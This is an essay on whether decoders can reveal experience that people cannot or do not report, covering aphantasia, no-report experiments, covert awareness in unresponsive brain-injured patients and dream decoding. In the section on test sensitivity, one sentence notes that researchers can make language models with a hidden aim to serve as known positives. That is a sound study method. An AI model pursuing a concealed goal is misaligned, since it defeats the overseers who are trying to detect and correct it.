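Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, deny that Chang and colleagues found imagery, because the activity that group decoded lacked the resemblance to perception that researchers normally associate with mental images. On this view, the decoder and the participants' denials are both correct, as they are with masked stimuli.

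Blomkvist's *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?* raises a similar difficulty. Unconscious imagery was supposed to explain how people with aphantasia remember and rotate things they cannot picture. It could do so if it had the same content and format as seeing, but then a decoder trained on seeing should be able to decode it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the representation may be transformed in some way. Blomkvist argues that it would then be unclear how the representation could function as an image, or why anyone should call it one. She still considers unconscious imagery a real possibility, because a single study could have missed it.

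Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, criticize the comparison of aphantasia with blindsight. They argue that blindsight patients usually do only slightly better than chance and feel that they are guessing, whereas people with aphantasia often perform normally and feel that they "just know" the answer, for example that spinach is darker than lettuce. They overstate the difference in performance, since the blindsight patient GY is almost perfect on some motion tasks, but the difference in knowledge is important. GY does not know what the experimenter has shown him, but someone with aphantasia knows exactly what she is trying to imagine. Asking her to guess the pattern would therefore reveal nothing, because she could answer from the instruction.

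Phillips proposes that aphantasia is usually a partial loss of imagery. He distinguishes imagery of how objects look, including their colour, from spatial imagery of where they are and how they are arranged. Brain damage can impair one and spare the other. One patient could no longer imagine colours, faces or animals properly but had excellent spatial imagery, and another showed the opposite pattern. If people with aphantasia lack only the imagery of appearance, their reports are largely correct, and their spatial imagery explains why they can mentally rotate shapes. The standard questionnaire would not detect this because it measures only how vivid an image is.

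This account explains both the normal performance and the missing bodily responses, while rival accounts don't easily explain both. It doesn't straightforwardly explain Chang's decoding result, because spatial imagery need not be specifically visual, and it isn't obvious why such imagery should appear in primary visual cortex on the unexpected side. Phillips concludes only that the two groups' representations differ in content or format.

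He also thinks that some people underreport. Of the people who scored 16, the lowest possible score on the questionnaire, 30% said they had occasional brief flashes of imagery when researchers asked them directly. Someone who scores 16 may therefore still have images sometimes, just as GY may have experienced something when he said "no".

### Cross-decoding as a test

In a later conference study, *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, Horikawa (2025) found that cross-decoding did work. He trained decoders on brain activity recorded while people with aphantasia looked at pictures of objects. The decoders predicted visual features at several levels of complexity, as computed by an image-recognition network. When he applied them to brain activity from the same people as they tried to imagine objects, the decoders identified the category of the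 imagined object more often than chance, and almost as accurately as in people with typical imagery.

In another conference study, Hong and Yoon (2026, *Aphantasia*) scanned four people, three with aphantasia. They could decode the orientation of gratings that participants saw, remembered or tried to imagine, and describe the representations as "sensory-like". They report decoding within each condition, which Chang and colleagues also managed, but they don't report training a decoder on one condition and testing it on another. Hong and Yoon also told participants what to imagine by showing arrows at the relevant orientation, so their decoder may have picked up activity caused by seeing or remembering an arrow.

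Horikawa's result is the more serious challenge to Chang's, but the two need not contradict each other. Chang and colleagues used striped patches and examined primary visual cortex, while Horikawa used objects and examined a wider set of visual areas. People with aphantasia might reproduce some of the brain's response to seeing a leopard without reproducing its response to a particular set of stripes.

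A decoder trained on attempts to imagine can only distinguish one attempt from another. Cross-decoding applies a decoder trained on seeing to those attempts, which tests whether they put the brain into a state similar to seeing. If they did not, the denial is easy to reconcile with the decodable information, because that information belongs to a different kind of state from the one the person denies having.

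A failure to cross-decode is still weak evidence that two states differ in kind. Chang and colleagues found a weaker response to seen patterns in people with aphantasia, which could have made it harder to train a good decoder. That is probably not the whole explanation, since a decoder trained and tested on seeing could decode the seen patterns. The reversal of sides may be more important. A decoder that relies on voxels in the right hemisphere will do badly if the relevant activity moves to the left, even if it is otherwise similar.

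Successful decoding could also reflect a shared concept rather than a shared image. Someone who sees a leopard and someone trying to imagine one are both thinking about leopards, and a decoder could detect that even if the second person formed no picture. Horikawa compared the decoded features with averages for whole categories of object, so knowing what kind of object one is thinking about might account for part of the match. A stronger test would be to have people imagine two leopards that differ only in their pose or the pattern of their spots.

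Even a perfect match would not show that the person had an image. Researchers associate perception-like activity with mental images because they found it in people who report having images. If they find the same activity in people who consistently deny having them, they could conclude either that the denials are wrong or that this activity is not sufficient for an experience. Horikawa takes his participants' reports at face value and draws the second conclusion. That is the more reasonable choice given the missing pupil and sweat responses, which are independent of both the reports and the scans.

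### Experiments that do not ask

If reports are this sensitive to wording and caution, researchers could study experience without asking for them. Even accurate reports pose a problem, because someone who reports what she sees has to attend to it, decide how to describe it and choose a response, all of which produces brain activity. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, Block argues that early research confused this activity with the activity responsible for the experience. The PFC, or prefrontal cortex, is at the front of the brain and is heavily involved in thinking and deciding.

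Binocular rivalry lets researchers track what a person is experiencing without asking her to report it. If one eye sees stripes drifting left and the other sees stripes drifting right, her eyes follow whichever motion she is currently experiencing, drifting with it and then jumping back. A camera can record these movements, so she doesn't need to press buttons. Frässle and colleagues used this method in 2014.

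Such experiments still depend on reports, as Block points out. Researchers first have to establish that eye movements follow experience in people who do report. They then assume the same holds for people who are not reporting, so they are again calibrating the method under one condition and using it under another.

Researchers used monkeys' eye movements, instead of reports, to infer which direction of motion the animals were experiencing during rivalry, and decoded that direction from electrodes in the prefrontal cortex. The decoders also worked when the experimenters physically alternated the two motions on the screen. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness have welcomed this result, because both theories give the prefrontal cortex an important role and it carried information about the experience even though nobody had asked for a report. A perception becomes conscious, according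 to global workspace theory, when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning and action, or, according to higher-order theories, when another state represents or monitors it.

Block objects that subjects may still think about something they are not asked about. A monkey with nothing to do but watch moving stripes may well notice which way they are going, and the decoder may be picking up that thought. He calls this the "bored monkey" problem. His critics reply that boredom would not reliably produce a specific thought for each stimulus. Block answers that the categorising could be automatic, in which case it would happen every time.

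He finds support in an experiment by Sergent and colleagues, who played people one of two French vowels hidden in noise. In some sessions the participants had to identify the vowel and report how audible it was. When a vowel was barely audible, it triggered either widespread brain activity or very little, and the widespread activity accurately predicted whether people would report hearing it. In other sessions participants did something unrelated to the vowels, such as watching for a green circle. The same two patterns appeared, although the widespread activity no longer included prefrontal areas involved in decision-making.

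In some of these sessions, the experimenters asked people whether the sound, their own thoughts, the task, or nothing was on their mind. When a vowel had triggered widespread brain activity, people tended to choose the sound. Sergent and colleagues concluded that this activity could predict whether someone was spontaneously aware of the vowel.

Block thinks the brain activity may predict whether people were thinking about the sound rather than whether they heard it. When asked what they had been thinking about, people chose the sound only 19% of the time overall, and 33% of the time when it was clearest. Yet at a range of volumes where they mostly gave other answers, people who had to identify the vowels were right about 95% of the time. It is hard to believe that people usually failed to hear such clear sounds just because they had something else to do. Block compares them to a lecturer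 who is painfully aware of a garbage truck outside the window but would say, if asked, that she was thinking about how to answer a question.

This shows that "What is on your mind?" is a poor substitute for "Did you hear anything?" A decoder validated against answers to the first question may miss experiences that people would report if asked the second. It does not prove that the participants heard the vowels while they were busy with something else, because ignoring a sound can make it less noticeable.

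Block's objection also bears on a conflict between prefrontal decoding and what people say. Three laboratories found that when people looked attentively at a picture for up to a second and a half, the related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortex lasted only a few hundred milliseconds. The viewers said they saw the picture the whole time. Some researchers have seriously considered that the viewers were wrong and were conscious of it only briefly. If prefrontal activity instead reflects thinking about the picture, there is no conflict, because a person can recognise a face in a fraction of a second and then go on looking at it.

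## Patients who cannot respond: awareness detected from brain activity alone

The people in those experiments could say what they saw or heard. A patient in a vegetative state after a severe brain injury opens her eyes and has periods of sleep and waking, but she doesn't speak, follow instructions or give any other sign of being aware. Because she cannot report her experience, a decoder's result can contradict only her doctors' conclusion, based on her behaviour, that she is unaware.

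### Asking for a response in the brain

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman five months after a road accident had left her in a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. In healthy volunteers, imagining tennis activates an area that helps plan movements, and imagining the walk activates areas involved in navigation. The woman showed both patterns on request, and the researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of the volunteers. They concluded that she was aware of herself and her surroundings.

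Her brain had also responded to ordinary spoken sentences, but that is much weaker evidence of awareness. *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury*, a 2021 research protocol, explains that sounds and touches can activate the brain without any cooperation from the patient. The imagery task requires the patient to cooperate by starting to imagine when she hears "imagine playing tennis", continuing until she hears "now just relax", and repeating this for five and a half minutes. For the same result to occur by accident, activity would have to rise in the right area after the first phrase, stay high until the second, and then fall, repeatedly. It would also have to do this in different areas when the phrase mentioned her house.

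Researchers use the term "covert awareness" for awareness that has no behavioural sign. They usually test for it by checking whether patients who follow no commands at the bedside follow them in brain activity. Those who do have a condition called cognitive motor dissociation.

In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others gave the two imagery tasks to 54 patients, some vegetative and some minimally conscious (showing slight or intermittent signs of awareness). Five could change their brain activity on request. When doctors examined those five again more thoroughly at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three, which removed much of the conflict between the scans and the diagnoses in those cases.

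### A disputed bedside test

Few hospitals can scan such patients, but most can record an EEG. In 2011 Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues asked 16 vegetative patients to imagine moving a hand or their toes whenever they heard a tone, and trained a classifier on each patient's EEG to distinguish the two imagined movements. It succeeded for three patients.

Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013), in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, re-examined the original data, which Cruse's team had given them along with the software. Their main objection was that the original analysis treated each trial as independent evidence. For one of the three patients, the classifier was right on 61% of 202 trials. If the trials were independent, a result that good would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the experimenters had grouped the trials into blocks,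 all "hand" or all "toe", and the patients' EEG contained muscle activity that varied from block to block. Trials in the same block therefore resembled each other whatever the patient was imagining. If there were a dozen blocks, the data were closer to 12 independent trials than 202, and a classifier that was only guessing would often get seven or eight out of 12 right.

When Goldfine and colleagues accounted for this, only one patient's result remained statistically significant, and it lost significance once they corrected for the number of tests. The healthy volunteers' results were still significant. A separate comparison of imagery with rest found no significant difference in any of the 16 patients.

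The stricter test, however, had very little statistical power. The one patient whose result was still significant before correction had completed four blocks of each kind. There are 70 ways to label eight blocks as four "hand" and four "toe", and these form 35 mirror-image pairs, so the lowest possible p-value was 1 in 35, or 0.029, which is what this patient got. With so little data, almost no single patient's result could stay significant after a correction for 16 patients, however well the patient followed the instructions. Goldfine and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that they were arguing only that the evidence for the signals was unconvincing, not that the signals were absent.

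Cruse and colleagues defended their work in a published reply. By then they had also tried a simpler task, described in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Cruse, Chennu and colleagues, 2012). They asked a patient to try to move each hand, with rests in between, and reported EEG evidence that the patient was trying. Doctors had repeatedly diagnosed this patient as vegetative over 12 years.

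The argument was about false alarms, which researchers can measure by running an analysis on recordings of people who were given no commands. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) did this for ten published EEG methods in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They took clinical recordings from 974 patients, paired each with an invented schedule of commands, and counted how many patients each method classed as positive. Seven methods flagged between 0% and 6.9% of patients. The other three flagged 14%, 22% and 23%, and had similar rates in 730 new patients.

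The method with the highest rate was published by Goldfine and colleagues in 2011. It treated related measurements within a single command as independent, an error much like the one they later found in Cruse's analysis. Once corrected, it flagged under 1% of new patients and still detected 93% of sessions in which people who had had a stroke imagined movements. Cruse's 2011 method flagged about 2% in a further set of recordings, four times what its own rule implies but far fewer than 3 in 16. This doesn't confirm the results for the three patients, because Goldfine's objection concerned muscle activity in their particular recordings.

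Repeating a test makes false alarms more likely. One method flagged 14% of patients after a single run and 63% after seven. This is worrying because patients' alertness fluctuates, which gives doctors good reason to retest them. Gorenshtein and colleagues warn that their figures are not clinical false-positive rates, because their recordings contained no commands. A patient who hears a command without following it may still respond to hearing it.

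Jan Claassen and colleagues tested patients much earlier, within days of a brain injury. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the procedure. The patient hears "keep opening and closing your right hand" and later "stop opening and closing your right hand", and a classifier predicts from the EEG which command came last. In Claassen's 2019 study, the classifier succeeded for 16 of 104 unresponsive patients (15%). A year later, 44% of those patients could look after themselves for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14% of the others.

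In the recordings without commands, Claassen's method flagged 6.9% of the first set of patients and 3.4% of the second. At those rates, three to seven of his 16 patients could have been false positives. The link with recovery suggests that most were not, since random errors would not predict who gets better. The link is weaker evidence of awareness, because a less damaged brain might both produce a more orderly EEG and recover faster.

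### Measuring what the tests miss

A test can also miss patients who are following the commands. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), which combined data on 353 adults from six centres in several countries. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and, within a week of it, a command-following test using fMRI, EEG or both. The bedside examiners did not know the brain results.

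Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed brain activity on fMRI or EEG that indicated they were following commands. The researchers also tested 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly, and fMRI or EEG detected command-following in only 43 of them (38%).

Those 112 patients are known positives, cases in which researchers already know that what they are looking for is present. Their results can therefore be used to measure the tests' sensitivity, which was 38%. The tests missed the other 62%. Researchers can create known positives among language models by training a model to have a hidden aim.

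Healthy volunteers passed much more often than patients, at rates of 70% to 100% when the centres tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16. Volunteers can lie still and concentrate for several minutes, whereas a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand once may be unable to imagine playing tennis repeatedly for half a minute at a time, or may be asleep when the scan starts. The tests were also strict, to avoid false alarms.

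The fMRI and EEG tests barely agreed with each other. Bodien and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two tests agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, and found values between 0.02 and 0.04. Tests that miss most cases can't agree very well. Suppose 60% of patients can follow commands, each test detects 30% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and the errors are independent. Kappa would be only about 0.09. The low agreement is therefore weak evidence against the tests, although it means neither can do much to confirm the other.

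### How many unresponsive patients can follow commands

If the tests miss so many people, more than 25% of the unresponsive patients could probably follow commands. Let *p* be the true share who could, *s* the sensitivity, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of patients unable to follow commands who pass anyway. The patients who pass are the detected ones plus the false alarms:

0.25 = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

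Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.25 − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With a sensitivity of 38%, *p* is about 66% if *f* is zero, 61% if *f* is 5%, and 54% if *f* is 10%. An *f* of 10% is plausible for patients who had both tests, because passing either one counted as a positive result, and two independent tests with a false-positive rate of 5% each would together wrongly flag nearly 10% of unaware patients.

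The result depends heavily on the assumption that the test is as sensitive in unresponsive patients as in those who visibly responded. The table gives the estimated share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands for other values of sensitivity.

| Sensitivity in unresponsive patients | No false positives | 5% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 80% | 75% |
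| 38% | 66% | 61% | 54% |
| 60% | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| 85%, as in healthy volunteers | 29% | 25% | 20% |

The assumption could fail in either direction. Cardiac arrest, which starves the whole brain of oxygen, accounted for 19% of the unresponsive patients and 11% of the responsive ones, and the tests seem to work badly after it. Among patients who visibly responded, the tests detected 1 of the 12 with cardiac arrest, compared with 30 of the 68 with a traumatic injury. This suggests that the tests are less sensitive in unresponsive patients and that the estimate of 66% is too low. But someone who is aware and cannot move may have a clearer mind than someone who can only just obey a simple request. In that case, the tests would detect awareness more easily in the unresponsive patients, and the estimate would be too high.

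The samples are also fairly small. Even if the assumption holds and there are no false alarms, chance variation alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 89%. The patients were not typical either. Some were enrolled by their families long after the injury, so they had survived and could reach a specialised centre. The share of unresponsive patients who passed ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

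*Can she hear me?* (2026) gives a figure of up to one in four for patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, another name for the vegetative state. But in the data of Bodien and colleagues, 101 of the 241 unresponsive patients were already considered minimally conscious, for instance because their eyes followed a moving object, so the percentages above are not the share of patients wrongly thought to be unconscious. Among the 140 diagnosed as comatose or vegetative, 28 (20%) passed. With a sensitivity of 38% and a false-positive rate of 5%, that implies that about 45% of these 140 could follow commands.

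### What a negative result means

Suppose a patient has a 61% chance of being able to follow commands, and she fails the test. Of every 100 patients who can follow commands, 62 fail, and of every 100 who can't, 95 fail. Failing therefore lowers her chance only to about 50%, whereas passing would have raised it to 92%. A negative result is weak evidence when a test has low sensitivity. If the test detected 99% of patients who could follow commands, failing it would lower her chance to under 2%, and her family could reasonably take that as evidence that she couldn't follow them.

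Doctors and families may use the results of these tests when they decide whether to continue life support. Guidelines are cautious about the tests. According to Gorenshtein and colleagues, the European guideline weakly recommends considering a command-following test with EEG or fMRI as part of a wider assessment, while the American one allows such tests when the bedside findings remain ambiguous. British guidelines from 2020 called for more research before routine use. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* points out that most patients diagnosed as vegetative fail the tests, and that failing does not mean that a patient is unaware.

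*Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025) describes a portable device, intended to make testing easier, that shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen. It detected responses to commands in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers, 8 of 13 minimally conscious patients and 8 of 23 unresponsive ones. The unresponsive patients who showed a response were somewhat more likely to follow commands within a week, but the numbers were too small to exclude chance.

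The other project, reported in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025), used a camera system rather than brain measurements to look for tiny facial movements after commands such as "open your eyes". In comatose patients, the system detected eye-opening 4.1 days earlier than clinicians did. Some patients who seem to respond only in their brain activity may therefore also be responding with movements too small for a doctor to notice.

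### From following a command to being conscious

The argument that Owen's patient was conscious starts from her brain activity, which changed as the instruction required, stayed that way for half a minute and stopped on cue. The likeliest explanation is that she understood the instructions, kept them in mind and deliberately followed them. People don't ordinarily do that unless they are conscious, so she probably was.

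Nachev and Husain (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that researchers could not securely infer either awareness or intention from her scans, since the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues answered that automatic responses to a word fade within seconds, and that a healthy volunteer did not show the sustained activity when hearing the same words in sentences that were not instructions. This makes an automatic response unlikely, though an injured brain may respond automatically in ways a healthy one does not.

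The neurologist Lionel Naccache raised a different difficulty, which The Psychologist reported at the time. The woman's scans showed no damage to the pathways that control movement, so he asked why she never moved on purpose if she was conscious and could act on purpose.

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks that patients who respond in the scanner are probably conscious, but that their responses do not show that they are acting intentionally. He compares them to people with severe akinetic mutism, who are awake but lie still and silent because they cannot form and maintain intentions to act. This would explain why Owen's patient did nothing unprompted. It is harder to explain how she kept up the imagery for half a minute, unless the instruction itself somehow sustained it.

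In *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, Nachev and Hacker (2010) extend the dispute to what the concepts mean. Peter Hacker, a philosopher known for his work on Wittgenstein, has long argued that we ascribe thoughts and experiences to a whole person on the basis of what she says and does. On this view, brain activity can only be correlated with them. Researchers established the correlation between tennis imagery and its brain pattern in people who could speak and move, but the patient can do neither. This is the problem of the calibration condition again, in a form that more data from healthy people cannot solve.

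The philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne defended inferring consciousness from brain activity in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010), though they thought the results only suggested consciousness in some patients and did not demonstrate it. Researchers normally infer that a person is conscious from her reports and other voluntary behaviour, and they use the scans to look for evidence of the same abilities. Anyone who rejects the inference for these patients therefore needs to explain why it works for everyone else.

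They also thought that this approach was too conservative, because it can't identify patients who are conscious but unable to follow instructions. They proposed treating consciousness as a natural kind, as chemists treat gold. Chemists began with samples that looked alike, found other properties those samples shared, and could then identify gold in samples that didn't look like it. In the same way, researchers might find a cluster of measurable abilities and brain properties that go together in conscious people, and then check how much of the cluster a patient has.

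Hacker's objection has some force as a warning, but it goes too far if it makes a person's consciousness depend on whether her muscles work. Someone who recovers from total paralysis and describes what the nurses said was conscious while paralysed. Nobody has clearly shown that a person can repeatedly follow a spoken instruction for half a minute while conscious of nothing. Blindsight is not a counterexample, because GY is awake and consciously hears the experimenter's instructions. Still, *From detection to decision* (2026) is right that researchers ultimately validate measures of consciousness against first-person reports, which these patients cannot give in the ordinary way.

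### Answers given through a scanner

Monti's team asked one patient six yes/no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking through his house for the other. They then compared his brain activity with his earlier scans for the two kinds of imagery. For five questions, the activity matched the imagery assigned to the correct answer. For the sixth, they found no clear activity of either kind. Random guessing would get all five answers right only one time in 32.

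His answers are better evidence of awareness than following a command would be. The cue to respond was the same word whether the right answer was yes or no, so it could not have triggered tennis imagery after one question and imagery of a walk after another. The difference had to come from the question and from what he knew about his family.

The patient was using an agreed code, as in the scheme that Rathkopf and colleagues discuss, so the decoded "yes" is his own report, made through the scanner instead of by voice. A decoder of this kind gives the patient a way to exercise first-person authority rather than competing with it.

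The decoded answer can still be wrong, either because the scanner misreads the patient's response or because he is mistaken about his own state. Suppose the researchers ask whether he is in pain, the scanner reads his answer correctly 90% of the time, and his answers about pain are correct 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the decoded answer is right about 86% of the time. If scanner errors are also independent from one attempt to the next, asking three times and taking the majority raises the scanner's accuracy to 97% and the overall accuracy to about 92%. More repetitions can't raise the overall accuracy above 95%, because they don't correct his mistakes about his own state.

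The researchers could look up the patient's father's name, but asking him about it showed only whether the scanner was reading his answers correctly. They had no independent way to check whether he was in pain. If he signalled "no" while a brain signature trained on other people's ratings indicated pain, they would face the same conflict as with a patient who can talk, and the scanner might also have misread his answer.

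Silence is harder to interpret than a wrong answer. When the scan showed no clear response to the sixth question, the patient might have fallen asleep, missed the question, not known the answer or decided not to give it. The researchers could not tell which, whereas a conscious person who can speak can usually be asked why they did not answer.

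## Dreams: reports made after waking compared with decoding during sleep

Researchers can't normally question a sleeper while she is dreaming, but unlike an unresponsive patient, she can wake up and describe the dream. By then she is in a different state, and she may have forgotten most of the dream, changed it while remembering it, or made it up on waking. Recording her brain activity while she sleeps avoids this delay, but researchers usually still have to rely on her later report to check what the activity means.

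### What can happen to a dream before anyone hears it

Mallett, Konkoly and colleagues, in *New strategies for the cognitive science of dreaming*, divide dream recall into four steps. The brain generates the dream and stores it, and after waking the person retrieves it and puts it into words. Information can be lost at any step, and people who have just woken are often too groggy to describe their dreams well. Someone who reports not dreaming may have dreamed and forgotten it.

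People sometimes know that they have forgotten a dream. Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, cites a study of non-REM sleep (sleep outside the rapid-eye-movement stage, which is known for vivid dreams). More than a third of the reports described "white dreams", in which people had the impression of having dreamed but could not recall any details.

Memory can also alter the report of a dream. *What I make up when I wake up* (Rosen, 2013) describes a person who woke from REM sleep and reported being chased in a dream without feeling afraid. In the morning, the same person said the dream had been frightening. Presumably the person had inferred that being chased must have been frightening, much as people in the choice experiments supplied plausible reasons for what they had done. The change shows that delay affects reports, though it doesn't prove that the first report was right. Rehearsing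 a report may not improve recall of the dream. In a study of 56 people, those who rehearsed their reports later gave the same account, with no more detail, which suggests that they were remembering the report rather than the dream.

General opinions about dreams are even less reliable. From about 1930 to 1960, most people who wrote about dreams thought they had little colour, but that view lost most of its support in the 1960s. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concluded that people don't know whether they dream in colour. Windt replies that Schwitzgebel has shown only that people's general opinions about their dreams are unreliable. In the only study that counted colour words in individual dream reports from the 1940s, the words were about as common as in later reports.

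### Whether dreams are experiences at all

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that the idea of having an experience while sound asleep makes no sense. He held that the only criterion for saying that someone dreamed is that she says so after waking, and that any sign of awareness during sleep would prove she was partly awake. In his view, a man who is frightened in a dream has not been frightened while asleep, just as a man who climbs a mountain in a dream has not climbed one.

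Like Hacker's argument about vegetative patients, this argument ties a mental state too closely to the behaviour by which people normally recognise it. Rosen points out that sleep scientists define sleep by brain activity, so a patient who acts out a dream during REM sleep counts as asleep. Windt adds that facts about how we use the word "experience" cannot show whether anything goes on in a sleeper's mind.

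Daniel Dennett's 1976 challenge is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the meaning of words. He suggested that the brain might compose dreams unconsciously during sleep and load them into memory, like cassettes, on waking. The person would then sincerely remember a dream she never experienced, and she could not tell that she hadn't experienced it.

Dennett's evidence included dreams that seem to anticipate events in the bedroom. In one experiment, a researcher dripped water on a sleeping man's back. The man reported that he had been singing in an opera, saw water fall on the soprano, ran over and bent down to her, and felt water dripping on his own back. The story seems to build up to the dripping before it happened, which would make sense if his brain had assembled it on waking. Rosen's less drastic explanation is that the man did have a dream but put its events into a neater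 order when he recalled it. Or the first drops may have entered the dream as water falling on the soprano.

Windt concedes that no experiment could force a determined supporter of the cassette theory to abandon it, because they could attribute any brain activity during sleep to unconscious composition. She still argues that dream reports are trustworthy, because the best explanation for them is that people have vivid experiences during sleep and describe them on waking. The cassette theory requires a special memory process that operates only for dreams, whereas recordings suggest that the brain stores memories in much the same way in sleep and waking.

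She also cites people with amnesia, who report images from the onset of sleep much like those healthy people report. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many people with amnesia can hold something in mind for half a minute, which might be long enough to report a newly loaded memory.

Windt trusts only reports given under good conditions, ideally when researchers wake people in a laboratory and question them at once. Her argument makes it reasonable to assume that such reports describe real experiences, but it has less bearing on how accurate they are. Rosen agrees that people have experiences in their sleep but thinks that their reports are often partly invented.

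### Decoding the last seconds before waking

*Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep* (Horikawa, Tamaki et al., 2013) compared dream reports with brain activity from just before the dreamer woke. Three people slept in an fMRI scanner while wearing EEG electrodes. The researchers studied the images people see as they fall asleep, because REM sleep usually begins only after about an hour and a half. When the EEG showed a pattern associated with dreaming, typically two or three minutes after sleep began, they woke the participant, asked what he had just seen, and let him go back to sleep. They repeated this until each participant had given at least 200 reports with visual content.

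Akst's *Decoding Dreams* quotes one participant who reported being somewhere like a television studio, where a man ran from left to right, stumbled, and got up laughing. To compare such reports with a decoder's output, the researchers picked out the words for visible objects and scenes and used a dictionary database to group them into categories, so that "boy" and "man" both became "male". This gave about 20 categories per person, and each report became a list of the categories it mentioned.

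The researchers then collected photographs of each category from the internet and showed them to the same participants while they were awake. They trained linear decoders on the brain activity recorded during this viewing, so the training labels came from the pictures, not the dream reports. They then applied the decoders to activity from the nine seconds before each awakening. This is cross-decoding, as in the aphantasia experiments, but from seeing to dreaming.

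In the simplest test, the decoder chose between two categories, such as "male" and "car", only one of which the participant had reported. It chose the reported one about 60% of the time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Figure Out What You See While You're Dreaming*, compared with 50% for guessing. It was better at telling a person from a scene than at telling a building from a street.

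*睡眠中の脳活動パターンからの夢の内容の解読*, Horikawa and Kamitani's Japanese summary of the study, reports that decoding was significantly better than chance for 137 of the 405 pairs tested. When the decoders had to detect whether each category was present, they succeeded for 18 of 60. If the researchers used the customary 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 successful pairs and three successful categories. The scores for reported categories were highest in the last 15 seconds before waking, and decoding worked best in the higher visual areas. An area that responds to faces was good for detecting people, and one that responds to places was good for detecting streets and buildings.

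Unreported categories also scored highly if they were closely related to one the participant had reported. Horikawa and Kamitani suggest that these objects may have been in the dream but missing from the report. Alternatively, the decoder may confuse related categories. The researchers could test this by showing awake participants a street with no buildings. If the score for "building" rises as much as it did during sleep, there is no need to suppose that the dream contained unreported buildings.

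### Why agreement supports both the decoder and the report

If the decoders had failed, it would have been very hard to say why, because there was no other record of the dreams. The participants might have forgotten their dreams or made up their reports. Or the reports might have been accurate, and the decoders, trained on waking activity, might not have worked during sleep. The decoder problem is a serious possibility, since *SI-SD* (2023), a project that decodes meaning from the EEG of 134 people awake and asleep, describes the neural patterns in the two states as substantially different.

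Success is more informative. Suppose exactly one of two objects was in the dream, and each was equally likely. As before, *d* and *r* are the probabilities that the decoder and the report are right. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *dr* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*). This can be rewritten as

½ + 2(*d* − ½)(*r* − ½)

If the reports were pure invention, *r* would be ½, the second term would be zero, and even a perfect decoder would agree with them only half the time. Agreement would also be 50% if the decoder were only guessing, however accurate the reports were. So, unless both sources are worse than guessing, agreement above 50% means that both carry some information about the dream, and 60% agreement means that each is right at least 60% of the time.

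Windt says that the reports in this experiment confirm the decoder, not the reverse, because a prediction counts as successful only if it matches the report. The researchers did score predictions this way, but the matches support both the decoder and the reports. Participants who invented their dreams on waking would have had no way to match a decoder trained on photographs.

However, the agreement rate doesn't show which source is better. A decoder that is right 61% of the time and reports that are right 95% of the time would agree on 60% of trials, and so would a 95% decoder and 61% reports. When the two disagree, the decoder would be right about 8% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. So an average of 60% is no reason to conclude that the man who reported dreaming of the television studio was really dreaming about a car.

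The argument also depends on the decoder's errors being independent of errors in the reports. A decoder trained on people's reports, like the pain decoders, could reproduce their mistakes, but this one was trained on photographs. It is harder to rule out a shared cause of both errors. A participant who fell asleep thinking about cars might have car-related activity in his visual areas and then invent a dream about a car on waking. The rise in scores just before waking is some evidence against this, since a lasting preoccupation would probably have raised them earlier too.

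None of this refutes Dennett. If the brain composes a dream about a car unconsciously and loads it into memory on waking, both the decoder and the report will indicate a car. The experiment better answers the worry that reports are mostly invented, but it covers only which kinds of object appeared, not the order of events or how the dreamer felt.

The decoder may not have detected anything like a picture. Horikawa and Kamitani (2017), in *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding*, reanalysed recordings from two of the participants using an image-recognition network. They could decode the network's intermediate and more abstract features of the dreamed objects, which help to recognise what something is. Merely thinking about cars might produce some of the same activity, and the same difficulty arose with imagined leopards.

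In *Making Your Dreams A Reality*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) convert brain scans of sleeping people into images, then use a language model to join the images into a story, which becomes a video. They say that participants' descriptions of their dreams serve mostly as general indicators of whether the method works, but output this ambitious would need a better check. A coherent video is little evidence of a coherent dream, because the language model is used to make the story coherent.

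### Predicting whether a sleeper will report a dream

Other researchers try to predict only whether a sleeper will report an experience. Francesca Siclari and colleagues repeatedly woke people during the night and asked whether they had just been experiencing anything. Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2023) released *Tononi Serial Awakenings*, a dataset of 261 of these awakenings in 36 people, all from N2, a stage of non-REM sleep. People reported an experience after 42% of the awakenings.

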